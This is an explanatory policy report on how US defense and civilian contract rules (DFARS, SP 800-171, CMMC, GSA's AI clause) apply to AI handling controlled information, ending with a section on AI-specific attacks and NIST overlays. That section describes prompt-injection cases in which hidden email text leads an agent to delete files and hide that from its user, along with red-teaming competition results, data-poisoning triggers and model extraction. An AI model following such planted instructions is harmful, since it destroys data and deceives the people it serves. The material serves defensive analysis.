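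Most of the instruction's other AI rules deal with AI that writes software. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and developers remain "fully accountable" for the code, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Staff may not put the department's non-public code into a generative AI service unless it runs on the department's systems and has approval. The supplier must promise not to use government data or prompts to train outside models.

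Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If one version of a coding model had inserted the same flaw in several programs, investigators could use those records to find other programs it was used on. The requirement doesn't clearly cover a model that answers staff's questions but isn't used to generate or test software. The dam agency's military counterpart would have the same reason to record which version gave an engineer a wrong answer, but would probably have to require that record itself.

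## What contractors must do when AI handles CUI

When a contractor keeps CUI on its own network, the Defense Department relies on a contract clause, a list of 110 security requirements and a score that the company usually calculates for itself, rather than on an authorization to operate signed by a government official. The clause, the requirements and the scoring don't mention AI, so contractors have to work out how rules about networks and files apply to a chatbot or a coding assistant.

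### The contract clause

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is the contract clause known as DFARS 252.204-7012. DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause covers CUI that the department marks and gives to the contractor, as well as CUI that the contractor develops, receives or stores in support of the contract. Code that an AI assistant writes for a Navy program could therefore be covered as soon as it is written, even if no one has labeled it.

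A contractor with CUI has four main duties:

- Protect its own systems according to SP 800-171.
- Use an outside cloud service for CUI only if the service meets a set standard.
- Report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.
- Put the same clause in subcontracts that involve CUI.

ISOO's ban on entering CUI into internet-enabled AI systems covers only agency personnel. The clause is the closest thing to a rule on public chatbots for a contractor's staff. An engineer who pastes CUI into a free chatbot sends it to an outside cloud service that almost certainly doesn't meet the standard.

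The engineer has probably also caused a reportable incident. Under the clause, a "compromise" includes disclosure to unauthorized people. It also includes violations of security policy in which an unintentional disclosure "may have occurred", so the term could apply even if nobody at the chatbot company read the text. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the contractor discovers the incident, so it may never start for a company that doesn't check which websites its engineers use.

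### What an outside AI service has to provide

A cloud service that holds a contractor's CUI must meet security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. It must also follow the clause's rules on reporting incidents, handing over malicious software, preserving evidence and giving investigators access.

The simplest choice is a service that already has a FedRAMP authorization at that level. For any other service, a 2023 Pentagon memorandum requires an accredited assessor to find that it meets every control in the baseline. The contractor has to obtain and check the evidence. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits CMMC assessors, calls the process "fraught with confusion" in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). Contractors must decide for themselves whether a supplier counts as a cloud service, and FedRAMP's recent changes have made its listings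 harder to interpret. For example, the clause still refers to "Moderate", while FedRAMP's new rules use classes.

Several companies may handle the same prompt to an AI tool. One might sell a coding assistant, another supply its model, and a third own the servers. If all three process the CUI, an authorization that covers only the servers isn't enough.

The duty to preserve evidence is also harder to meet when a service deletes prompts at the end of each session. A contractor can keep its own log of prompts, but that log will contain CUI and need the same protection as the original files.

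Even a FedRAMP Moderate service may not be enough for military technical data, because much of that data is also subject to export controls. Letting a foreign engineer at the cloud company see it can count as an export, so many contractors pay for government versions of commercial software. The Cyber AB bought one for its own CUI and lists the licenses among its five biggest burdens.

### The 110 requirements and the newer editions

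Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements in 14 families. NIST derived the requirements largely from the moderate baseline in SP 800-53, leaving out controls that don't directly protect confidentiality or that only the government would need. Each requirement is a sentence or two long. A companion document divides them into 320 objectives for assessors to check, and a contractor must meet every objective under a requirement to pass it.

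Many SP 800-171 requirements, such as limiting access and analyzing changes in advance, apply to a coding assistant much as the matching SP 800-53 controls apply to the dam assistant. Neither SP 800-171 nor the moderate baseline limits how often an AI system may be wrong.

NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024 with 97 requirements in 17 families. The lower number is misleading because NIST merged many of the old requirements and made others more detailed. The new families cover planning, acquisition and supply chain risk. Under one new requirement that would be useful for AI, contractors must hold outside service providers to security requirements and monitor their compliance. Revision 3 also leaves agencies to set some values, such as how often to review accounts. The Defense Department published its values in April 2025.

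The department still holds contractors to Revision 2. The clause originally required whichever edition was in effect when the department asked for bids, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts automatically. The department prevented that with a class deviation, an instruction to its contracting officers to use different wording. ND-ISAC, the defense industry's information-sharing group, has posted it as *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

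SP 800-172 adds requirements for CUI in critical programs that foreign intelligence services are likely to target. The 2021 edition has 35, of which CMMC uses 24. Those 24 include a 24-hour security operations center, regular searches for intruders already inside the network, and penetration tests at least once a year. CMMC leaves out dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a critical operation. That may be the most useful of the 35 for a company whose AI agents can delete files or send email.

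### The three CMMC levels

CMMC mostly checks whether contractors meet requirements they already have. In October 2024, the department published the rule that created the program, and the rule took effect that December, according to the Federal Register (2025). A second rule brought CMMC into contracts starting November 10, 2025.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
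| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| 2 (Third-party) | CUI in most contracts, as planned | The same 110 | An accredited assessment company, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

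Federal contract information is information a company receives or produces under a government contract that isn't meant for the public. It is a much broader category than CUI. One of the 15 safeguards is to control the use of outside computer systems, so even a contractor with no CUI can't let its staff paste contract documents into whichever chatbot they like.

Each year, a senior person at the company must affirm in a government database that the company still complies. The database also holds the scores.

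### Scoring a company that uses a coding assistant

Suppose a 60-person company writes flight-control software for a Navy drone. The source code is CUI, and the company meets all 110 requirements, which gives it the top score of 110. Then 12 of its engineers install a public AI coding assistant. Whenever an engineer asks for help, the assistant sends the open file and parts of related files to the supplier's cloud, where a model writes a suggestion.

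The company starts by working out what the assessment covers. The CMMC rule, 32 CFR Part 170, sorts equipment by its connection to CUI:

| Equipment | Category | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' laptops and the code library | CUI assets | All 110 requirements |
| Firewall and login server | Security protection assets | The requirements relevant to their job |
| Sales laptops that could open CUI, though company policy forbids it | Contractor risk managed assets | A description in the security plan, and limited checks if that is inadequate |
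| Test rig for the drone | Specialized asset | A description in the security plan and how the company manages the risk |
| Payroll system on a separate network | Out of scope | That it cannot handle CUI |
| The AI supplier's cloud | Outside cloud service with CUI | FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent |

Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company, notes that factory equipment is also a specialized asset. If the contractor ran the model on its own server instead, the server would be a CUI asset subject to all 110 requirements. The assistant's logs and any searchable index it built from the code would need the same protection.

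The scoring method in the same rule weights each requirement 5, 3 or 1, depending on how much harm its absence could cause. The exception is the requirement for a security plan, which has no weight because a company without a plan can't be scored at all. A company that had a plan but failed every other requirement would score −203.

With the public assistant, the company could fail five requirements:

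| Requirement | Why the company fails | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.3, control the flow of CUI | The code leaves by a route that nobody approved | 1 |
| 3.1.20, control the use of external systems | Nobody checked the service before it received CUI | 1 |
| 3.13.11, protect CUI with government-validated encryption | The supplier encrypts the code, but the company can't show that the encryption is validated | 3 |
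| 3.13.1, monitor and control traffic at the network boundary | The firewall lets the code out unexamined | 5 |
| 3.4.8, prevent the use of unauthorized software | The engineers installed the assistant themselves | 5 |

The first three failures would be hard to dispute, and they bring the score to 110 − 1 − 1 − 3 = 105. The last two depend on the facts. If the security staff had approved the software, for example, the company might keep the points for 3.4.8. If it fails both requirements, its score drops to 105 − 5 − 5 = 95.

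The company would get no Level 2 status with either score, although both meet the minimum of 88, or 80% of 110. A company that reaches 88 with some requirements unmet can get a conditional status and has 180 days to fix the rest, but the rule limits which fixes it can postpone. It can postpone fixing the encryption failure and most 1-point requirements, but not the 5-point requirements or 3.1.20, even though 3.1.20 is worth only one point.

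These weights suit older threats better than this one. A contractor that sends the source code for a military drone to an unvetted company loses one point under 3.1.3 and another under 3.1.20, while one with no protection against malicious software loses five. A contractor loses no points for breaking the FedRAMP rule for cloud services, because that rule is not among the 110 requirements, so a contracting officer who looked only at the score would miss the most serious problem.

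The company could return to a perfect score of 110 by moving its engineers to an authorized service and updating its security plan. It would still have an incident to report, and it couldn't take back the code the engineers had already sent. The score also doesn't measure whether the assistant writes good code, so the company might lose no points if the assistant introduced an error into the drone's landing routine.

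### Why the department suspended third-party assessments

On July 13, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which was due to start on November 10, 2026. Phase 2 would generally have required contractors with CUI to pass an assessment by an accredited outside company to win new contracts. Under a companion memo, program managers and contracting officers must remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

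Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers must remove the requirements from an existing contract before its next option period or at its next scheduled administrative modification. Because those dates vary by contract, two companies doing similar work could have different terms for months.

In the Department of War announcement, Davies blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. There were also too few assessors. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 77,000 companies would need a third-party assessment. The Cyber AB counts about 2,000 certifications since early 2025 and just over 110 assessment companies. To assess 77,000 contractors every three years, each assessment company would have to complete about 230 assessments a year, or nearly one every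 working day. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands of assessors. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028, when the original plan called for full capacity.

A task force had 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures" (quoted in the law firm McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). It asked companies seven questions, reprinted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, about costs, the most and least useful controls, commercial security products and self-assessment. None mentioned AI, although section 1513 of the 2026 defense act identifies programs such as CMMC as a way to impose AI security requirements.

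More than 1,100 responses arrived, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said people, not AI, were reading all of them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some level of reform. This is weak evidence of industry opinion because companies chose whether to respond, and those that found CMMC expensive had the most reason to do so.

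Davies also objected to CMMC's "point-in-time assessments", which show whether a company complied on the day but not whether it is secure a year later. This objection is particularly strong for AI. If the drone company's engineers installed their assistant a month after an assessment, an assessor might not discover it for almost three years.

Contractors also complained that the department marks CUI inconsistently. If an office marks ordinary drawings as CUI, a machine shop may have to meet 110 requirements for no good reason. If the office fails to mark sensitive drawings, engineers may believe they can safely put them into a public chatbot. Universities have a similar complaint. EDUCAUSE, the higher education technology association, asked the department to keep CUI requirements out of research contracts that aren't expected to involve CUI, and said that managing and documenting compliance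 often costs more than the security measures themselves (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address CMMC's long-standing problems. The Department of War says CMMC is paused in Phase 1, with self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

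### The case for outside assessors

The department created CMMC because contractors had been overstating their compliance. Katie Arrington, who led its creation as a Pentagon official, defended it in Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*. She argues that adversaries noticed the unverified promises long before Washington did, and that the department should keep the standard but apply it more precisely. Officials decide by hand what counts as CUI, so two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face very different assessments.

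Arrington proposes having AI review contracts and statements of work first and flag likely CUI for a contracting official to decide on. This could reduce the inconsistency that contractors complain about. But because these documents may contain CUI, the department or contractor would need an approved AI system before starting the review.

The Cyber AB says there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks. It has an interest in saying so, because it accredits the companies that do them. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive. Its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice and government assessments it later went through. It also says that security staff may hesitate to report failings that their bosses could treat as poor performance. A security manager who had approved the drone company's coding assistant would have the same reason to hesitate.

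People without that interest have made similar arguments. MITRE (2024) called independent in-person audits a "fundamental necessity" when the department was drafting the CMMC rule. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) warns that a company can have written policies on CUI without knowing where its CUI is. The paper also accepts that the pause may be justified if it leads to a program that works at scale. An opinion piece in DefenseScoop called unverified self-assessment "an honor system".

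The two sides have some common ground, since Davies wants continuous checks and The Cyber AB wants companies to get credit for monitoring their systems continuously. A certified contractor that makes a significant change to its network must now pay for a full new assessment, which discourages improvements. The Cyber AB proposes letting assessors examine only what has changed. For AI, that would be better than either a full assessment every three years or no assessment. When the drone company added a coding assistant, an assessor could have checked where the code goes without rechecking the locks and visitor logs.

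The Cyber AB also suggests accepting some commercial security certifications in place of FedRAMP for cloud services, or assessing only the controls that matter for the contractor's CUI. This would give small companies more AI tools to choose from, but a general certification may not cover what an AI supplier does with prompts, such as keeping them to train its next model.

### What still binds contractors, and who enforces it

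The suspension affects who checks a contractor, but the contractor still has to follow the clause, meet the 110 requirements, post its score and affirm its compliance each year. The department also deleted the separate clause that required contractors to have a current assessment, and CMMC alone now covers that duty, according to the lawyer Bartolanzo. Third-party assessments may not return in their old form, because the task force's job included evaluating alternatives to them, according to Greenberg Traurig's alert *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

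Without routine outside assessments, much of the enforcement depends on the False Claims Act. Under this law, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a company's own IT staff are the people most likely to expose a false score.

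The defense contractor MORSECORP settled with the Justice Department for $4.6 million in March 2025 after reporting a badly wrong self-assessment score. The company reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant told it the following year that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It had also used an outside firm to host its email without making sure that the firm met the FedRAMP Moderate standard. A contractor would create the same problem by sending CUI to an AI service that doesn't meet that standard.

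In September 2025, a Georgia Tech research affiliate agreed to pay $875,000 to settle allegations that included reporting a false cybersecurity score of 98. The government said the score described a "fictitious" environment instead of the systems researchers used. The affiliate did not admit liability. A company could make a similar mistake with AI by scoring only its protected CUI network while its engineers work on the same files through an AI assistant outside that network.

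Lawyers expect the suspension to increase this risk. Ramish and Prince point out in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that contractors must still affirm their self-assessed status to stay eligible for contracts, and any overstatement could expose them to a lawsuit. Contractors also lose a possible defense. Before the suspension, Crowell & Moring argued in *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims* that passing an outside assessment would help a company show it had acted honestly. EDUCAUSE has asked for a "safe harbor" for organizations that follow published guidance and document their efforts, but for AI, the department would first have to publish that guidance.

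The False Claims Act punishes knowing falsehoods, including reckless ones, but not honest mistakes. A company that approved a public chatbot for CUI and then affirmed full compliance would face a serious risk of liability. If an engineer secretly put CUI into a chatbot despite training and a block on the website, the company would probably not be liable. The CUI would have leaked in both cases, so the Act does less to protect the government's information than its money.

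### Civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued its own AI clause in the fall of 2026, effective October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency use the clause before finishing a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause applies when the government buys AI. It doesn't cover AI that contractors use internally, unless they deliver it to the government, the government has access to it, or a contracting officer says otherwise.

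The clause would apply if a contractor sold GSA a chatbot, but normally not if the contractor's staff used that chatbot to draft a report for GSA, even if they entered CUI. The contractor would have to look to the rest of its contract for the rules on that use.

For AI that the government does buy, GSA's clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output more biased or makes it less truthful. Most of the older rules don't cover such changes. FedRAMP's notice rules, for example, depend mainly on where federal data goes. Under GSA's clause, a supplier that replaced a model with a less truthful one would have to report it even if the data stayed in the same place. The supplier can report only a decline it notices, but the government may run its own automated tests and suspend a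 model at any time.

The clause also defines "government usage context", meaning information that exists because the government used AI and that either reveals how the government works or allows inferences about its nonpublic activities. For example, a list of investigators' questions to a chatbot could show which company they are investigating, even if no single question contains CUI. Covering this risk improves on rules that cover only the documents staff put in.

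The clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. A prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government, doesn't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish the code, training data and weights. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are published. The distinction makes sense for security, because outsiders can inspect training data for tampering but can learn much less from weights alone.

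In January 2025, the government proposed a general CUI rule, separate from GSA's clause, for contractors at all agencies. They would have to follow SP 800-171 on their own systems and report a suspected CUI incident within eight hours, compared with 72 under the Defense Department's clause. They would also receive a standard form identifying the CUI a contract involves. In July 2026, Greenberg Traurig still described the rule as proposed. Until it is final, civilian agencies have to write CUI protections into their own contracts, and a company that works for several agencies may have to check each contract before its staff can use the same AI tool.

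## Attacks specific to AI, and the controls being written against them

Most of the technical requirements for agencies and contractors come from SP 800-53, which NIST wrote for software that does only what it was programmed to do. A language model may also follow instructions in an email it processes, and attackers can exploit that. They can also corrupt a model's training data, tamper with its weight files, or copy its abilities by querying it enough times.

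NIST describes these attacks in AI 100-2, a taxonomy whose current edition dates from March 2025. It covers predictive models, which produce a score or a category, separately from generative models, which produce text, images or code. Within each group, NIST sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's aim, which may be to make the system unusable, corrupt its results, extract private information or, with generative models, get around limits on misuse. Each attack has a code that other documents can cite, but AI 100-2 itself places no requirements on agencies.

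| Attack | Nearest control in SP 800-53 | In the moderate baseline? | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Yes | Input in the wrong format | Instructions in ordinary prose |
| Poisoned training data | SR-4, Provenance | No | Data from an unknown source | Bad data from a known source |
| Tampered model files | SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Yes | Changes made after the developer signed the files | Changes made before that |
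| Theft through answers | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Someone sending out the weights | Someone asking many ordinary questions |

### Prompt injection

In an AI agent, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence priority over others, but a model may still treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

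Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarize 40 emails captured from a foreign shipping company. One email contains a line of white text saying that the analyst has approved deleting the folder on port visits and doesn't want the summary to mention the deletion. If the model follows that line, it deletes the folder and gives the analyst a summary that leaves this out.

Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't prevent prompt injection. Intelligence agencies collect adversaries' writing, and a cross-domain solution that scans files for malware could let through an instruction in plain English. Disconnection does limit the damage. A hijacked agent on a Secret network can't email files to an outsider, but it can still delete or alter them.

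Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands in SQL, the usual database language, into a web form that expected a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. SP 800-53 recommends this kind of separation in enhancement SI-10(6), Injection Prevention. Current language models have no equivalent barrier. In an outline of new AI controls, NIST (2026) suggests checking input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Commands in ordinary language are harder to detect, because they don't follow a fixed grammar like SQL's and an attacker can phrase "delete the folder" in countless ways.

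### How often prompt injection works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes January 2025 tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's effort. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free program that simulates office, travel, chat and banking work. In each test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a legitimate task and came across text containing instructions to do something harmful.

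The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although they were written for office work.

Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. Across five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the success rate must have been much lower on some tasks than on others. An agency should therefore look at the rate for the action it fears most as well as the average.

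*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To count as successful, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

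About 3% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that users could consider these differences in attack success rates when choosing a model.

Those rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve with the same number of attempts, because competitors could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to do it, and the organizers turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Competitors also chose which models to attack, so the effort was uneven across models.

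Attacks also carry over from one model to another, which is more worrying for a classified network. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the other models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An adversary could develop an attack against a model that anyone can rent, then plant the attack in documents likely to reach a Secret network.

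### Results for current models

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a test by Gray Swan, using 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. With up to 15 tries per attack, the attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The comparison may be uneven, because Anthropic's general safety filters were on and the other companies' public services may or may not have had extra safeguards.

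Fable 5.1 did much worse against an attacker that adapts. The added safeguard in most of these tests is a set of probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguard also includes a filter that can block the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Success without the added safeguard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
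| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer screen, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser, attacks prepared on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker unrealistic because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A foreign intelligence service could also make repeated attempts, but it would rarely get to practice on the exact task. The safeguard cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguard.

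When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An agency that authorized a service like this based on its newest model would often be relying on a different one. In the harder coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

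Scores also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries. In September, Anthropic put that figure at 4.8%, after adding 670 new attacks and changing how it ran the test. Results have also improved. VentureBeat reported in February that a Claude agent operating a computer screen without safeguards had a breach rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. Anthropic has since released another version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

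These detailed figures are of limited use to the Defense Department, which in September was preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models. It would need comparable tests of the models it keeps, run with the tools and safeguards it uses on its own networks.

Even a low attack success rate matters when an agent reads many malicious documents. If each document had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower.

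Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for defenses in the system around the model. One design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted emails but has no tools, and it may return only fixed fields, such as a ship's name and a date. The second can use tools but never sees the emails. SI-10 is useful again because ordinary software can check that a date field contains a date. But the second model can't use anything that doesn't fit in the fields, which rules out many of the summaries analysts want. An agency can also limit what the agent can do, so that a hijacked agent causes less damage.

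### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data to teach the model a behavior the attacker wants. The behavior may appear only when the input contains a certain phrase or pattern, called a trigger. A model that helps sort satellite images could learn to label a missile launcher as a truck whenever a particular pattern is painted on the launcher's roof, and tests that didn't include the pattern wouldn't reveal the problem.

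Attackers may not need to control much of a model's training data. In an October 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model give false answers about missile launchers.

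Inspecting a sample of documents is a poor defense against poisoning. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 million and reviewers read 10,000 at random, they have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and they might not recognize it.

Under SR-4, an agency records where its data came from and who has handled it since. This helps with large web datasets, which are sometimes only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the page after the dataset's publisher has checked it. If the publisher also released a hash of each page, the agency could detect the change through the integrity checks covered by SI-7. Neither control helps if the page was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

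Classified archives have the same weakness. A foreign service that feeds false reports to an agent it has identified may be misleading today's analysts and poisoning a future model. The archive's records would correctly show the source of each report. SR-4 would still be valuable afterward, because the agency could use those records to find everything else from that source and retrain the model without it.

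### Tampered model files

Some model file formats can contain program code as well as numbers. Malicious code that an attacker hides in such a file may run as soon as someone loads the model. SI-3, the control on malicious code, covers this attack. An agency can avoid much of the risk by accepting only formats that hold numbers and labels.

Tampered weights are hard to detect. SI-7 covers the hash check staff run when moving a model to a Secret network, but that check can't detect tampering that happened before the developer signed the files.

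Most agencies can't train a large model themselves, so they have to use someone else's. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), says that buyers have "little or no method of determining the risks" of running such a model because "models are essentially opaque". An agency can test the model's behavior for signs of tampering, but a hidden trigger could be almost any phrase.

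### Theft of a model through its answers

An attacker without access to a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model on them. Developers call this distillation when they do it to their own models, and AI 100-2 calls the attack model extraction.

Under SC-7(10), an organization prevents people from sending information out of its system without permission. Monitoring software could notice someone uploading a terabyte of weights. In an extraction attack, though, the information leaves in answers that the system is supposed to give.

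Per-user limits miss an attacker who spreads requests across many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 messages per account, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks, so developers have to look for patterns across accounts. Claude Fable 5 also screens individual requests for signs of distillation and can refuse suspicious ones or pass them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

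On a classified network, every user has a clearance and a known identity, so thousands of fake accounts are unlikely. The greater danger is an insider who takes answers containing secrets off the network, which would be a serious leak even if nobody trained a model on them. A stolen copy of a military model could also let an adversary rehearse prompt injections. NIST similarly warns in its outline that information about a model can help attackers develop more sophisticated attacks.

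### How an overlay changes a control

Agency staff already have reasons to want clearer rules. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, reports that CAISI has said concerns about agent security "hinder adoption today" in government. The institute is a think tank that wants agencies to use more agents.

NIST's main response is a set of overlays for AI. According to NIST, an overlay can select controls from SP 800-53, modify them, fill in the blanks they leave for agencies, and add guidance. For AI, NIST starts with the attacks in AI 100-2, matches them to controls, identifies which controls an agency should already have, and tailors the selection to a particular use.

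The January 2026 outline contains 11 worked examples. One is RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning:

| Part of RA-5 | Before, in SP 800-53 | After, in the outline |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | A blank for the agency to fill in with a frequency or a random process | At deployment, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals the agency sets according to risk |
| What to consider | The system and the applications it hosts | Also machine learning frameworks, specialized libraries, changing computing resources and model files |

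The change would help the agency with the dam assistant. If the agency scanned on the first of every month and the cloud company replaced the model on the second, the new model could run for weeks before the next scan. Under the overlay, the agency would scan after the replacement, although FedRAMP's rules let the company wait 10 business days before announcing it. The scan might find an outdated library, but it wouldn't reveal that the new model was easier to hijack. NIST fills in only part of the blank, because the agency still has to choose the regular interval.

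Six of the 11 examples are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that adopted them would be adding safeguards. But NIST doesn't change the requirement in any of the 11. Apart from the new scanning times in RA-5, it changes only the discussion that accompanies each control, which explains the control but doesn't impose requirements.

Some of that guidance would still be useful. Under CM-4, which covers the effects of changes, the outline warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". The administrator's instruction to the dam assistant to keep its answers short was such a change. Under SA-15(1), on quality metrics, NIST expects an agency not to deploy models that miss its own quality targets, though the agency could set those targets low.

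### Which overlays exist so far

NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail
- Adapting and using generative AI, such as the dam assistant
- Using a single AI agent
- Using several agents together
- Developing AI systems

None of the five is final. NIST intended to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, NIST's status page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, with no public draft of any overlay.

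The page's title comes from a September 29 executive order that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is now COSIS. Older documents keep their names, so it helps to search for both when looking for the overlays.

NIST planned to publish the agent overlays last, although the best-measured attacks are on agents. The January outline covers only predictive AI. Its examples cite AI 100-2's codes for poisoning, model extraction and other attacks, but not those for prompt injection.

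*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It is not an overlay, because it does not adapt individual SP 800-53 controls.

### What the moderate baseline assumption means for classified systems

NIST wrote the overlays assuming that an agency has rated its AI system moderate and already has the moderate baseline in place. This lets NIST concentrate on risks specific to AI. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

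A classified system doesn't use the moderate baseline that the overlay is built on, because its engineers choose controls under CNSSI 1253. A system rated high for confidentiality and low for integrity could have stricter access rules than that baseline requires but weaker checks for altered files. The engineers would have to check that their system has each control from the baseline that the overlay depends on.

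The engineers would also have to combine the AI overlay with the one for classified information. If the overlays gave different values for the same blank, the stricter one would normally apply, but it isn't always obvious which is stricter. Keeping full records of prompts for longer, for example, helps investigators but leaves more classified text to protect.

It isn't clear that agencies would have to use the overlays on classified networks. Under NSPM-12, NIST's standards are the default minimum for national security systems, but NIST plans to publish the overlays as interagency reports, which are not mandatory standards. The Committee on National Security Systems could settle the question by adopting the overlays in a directive.

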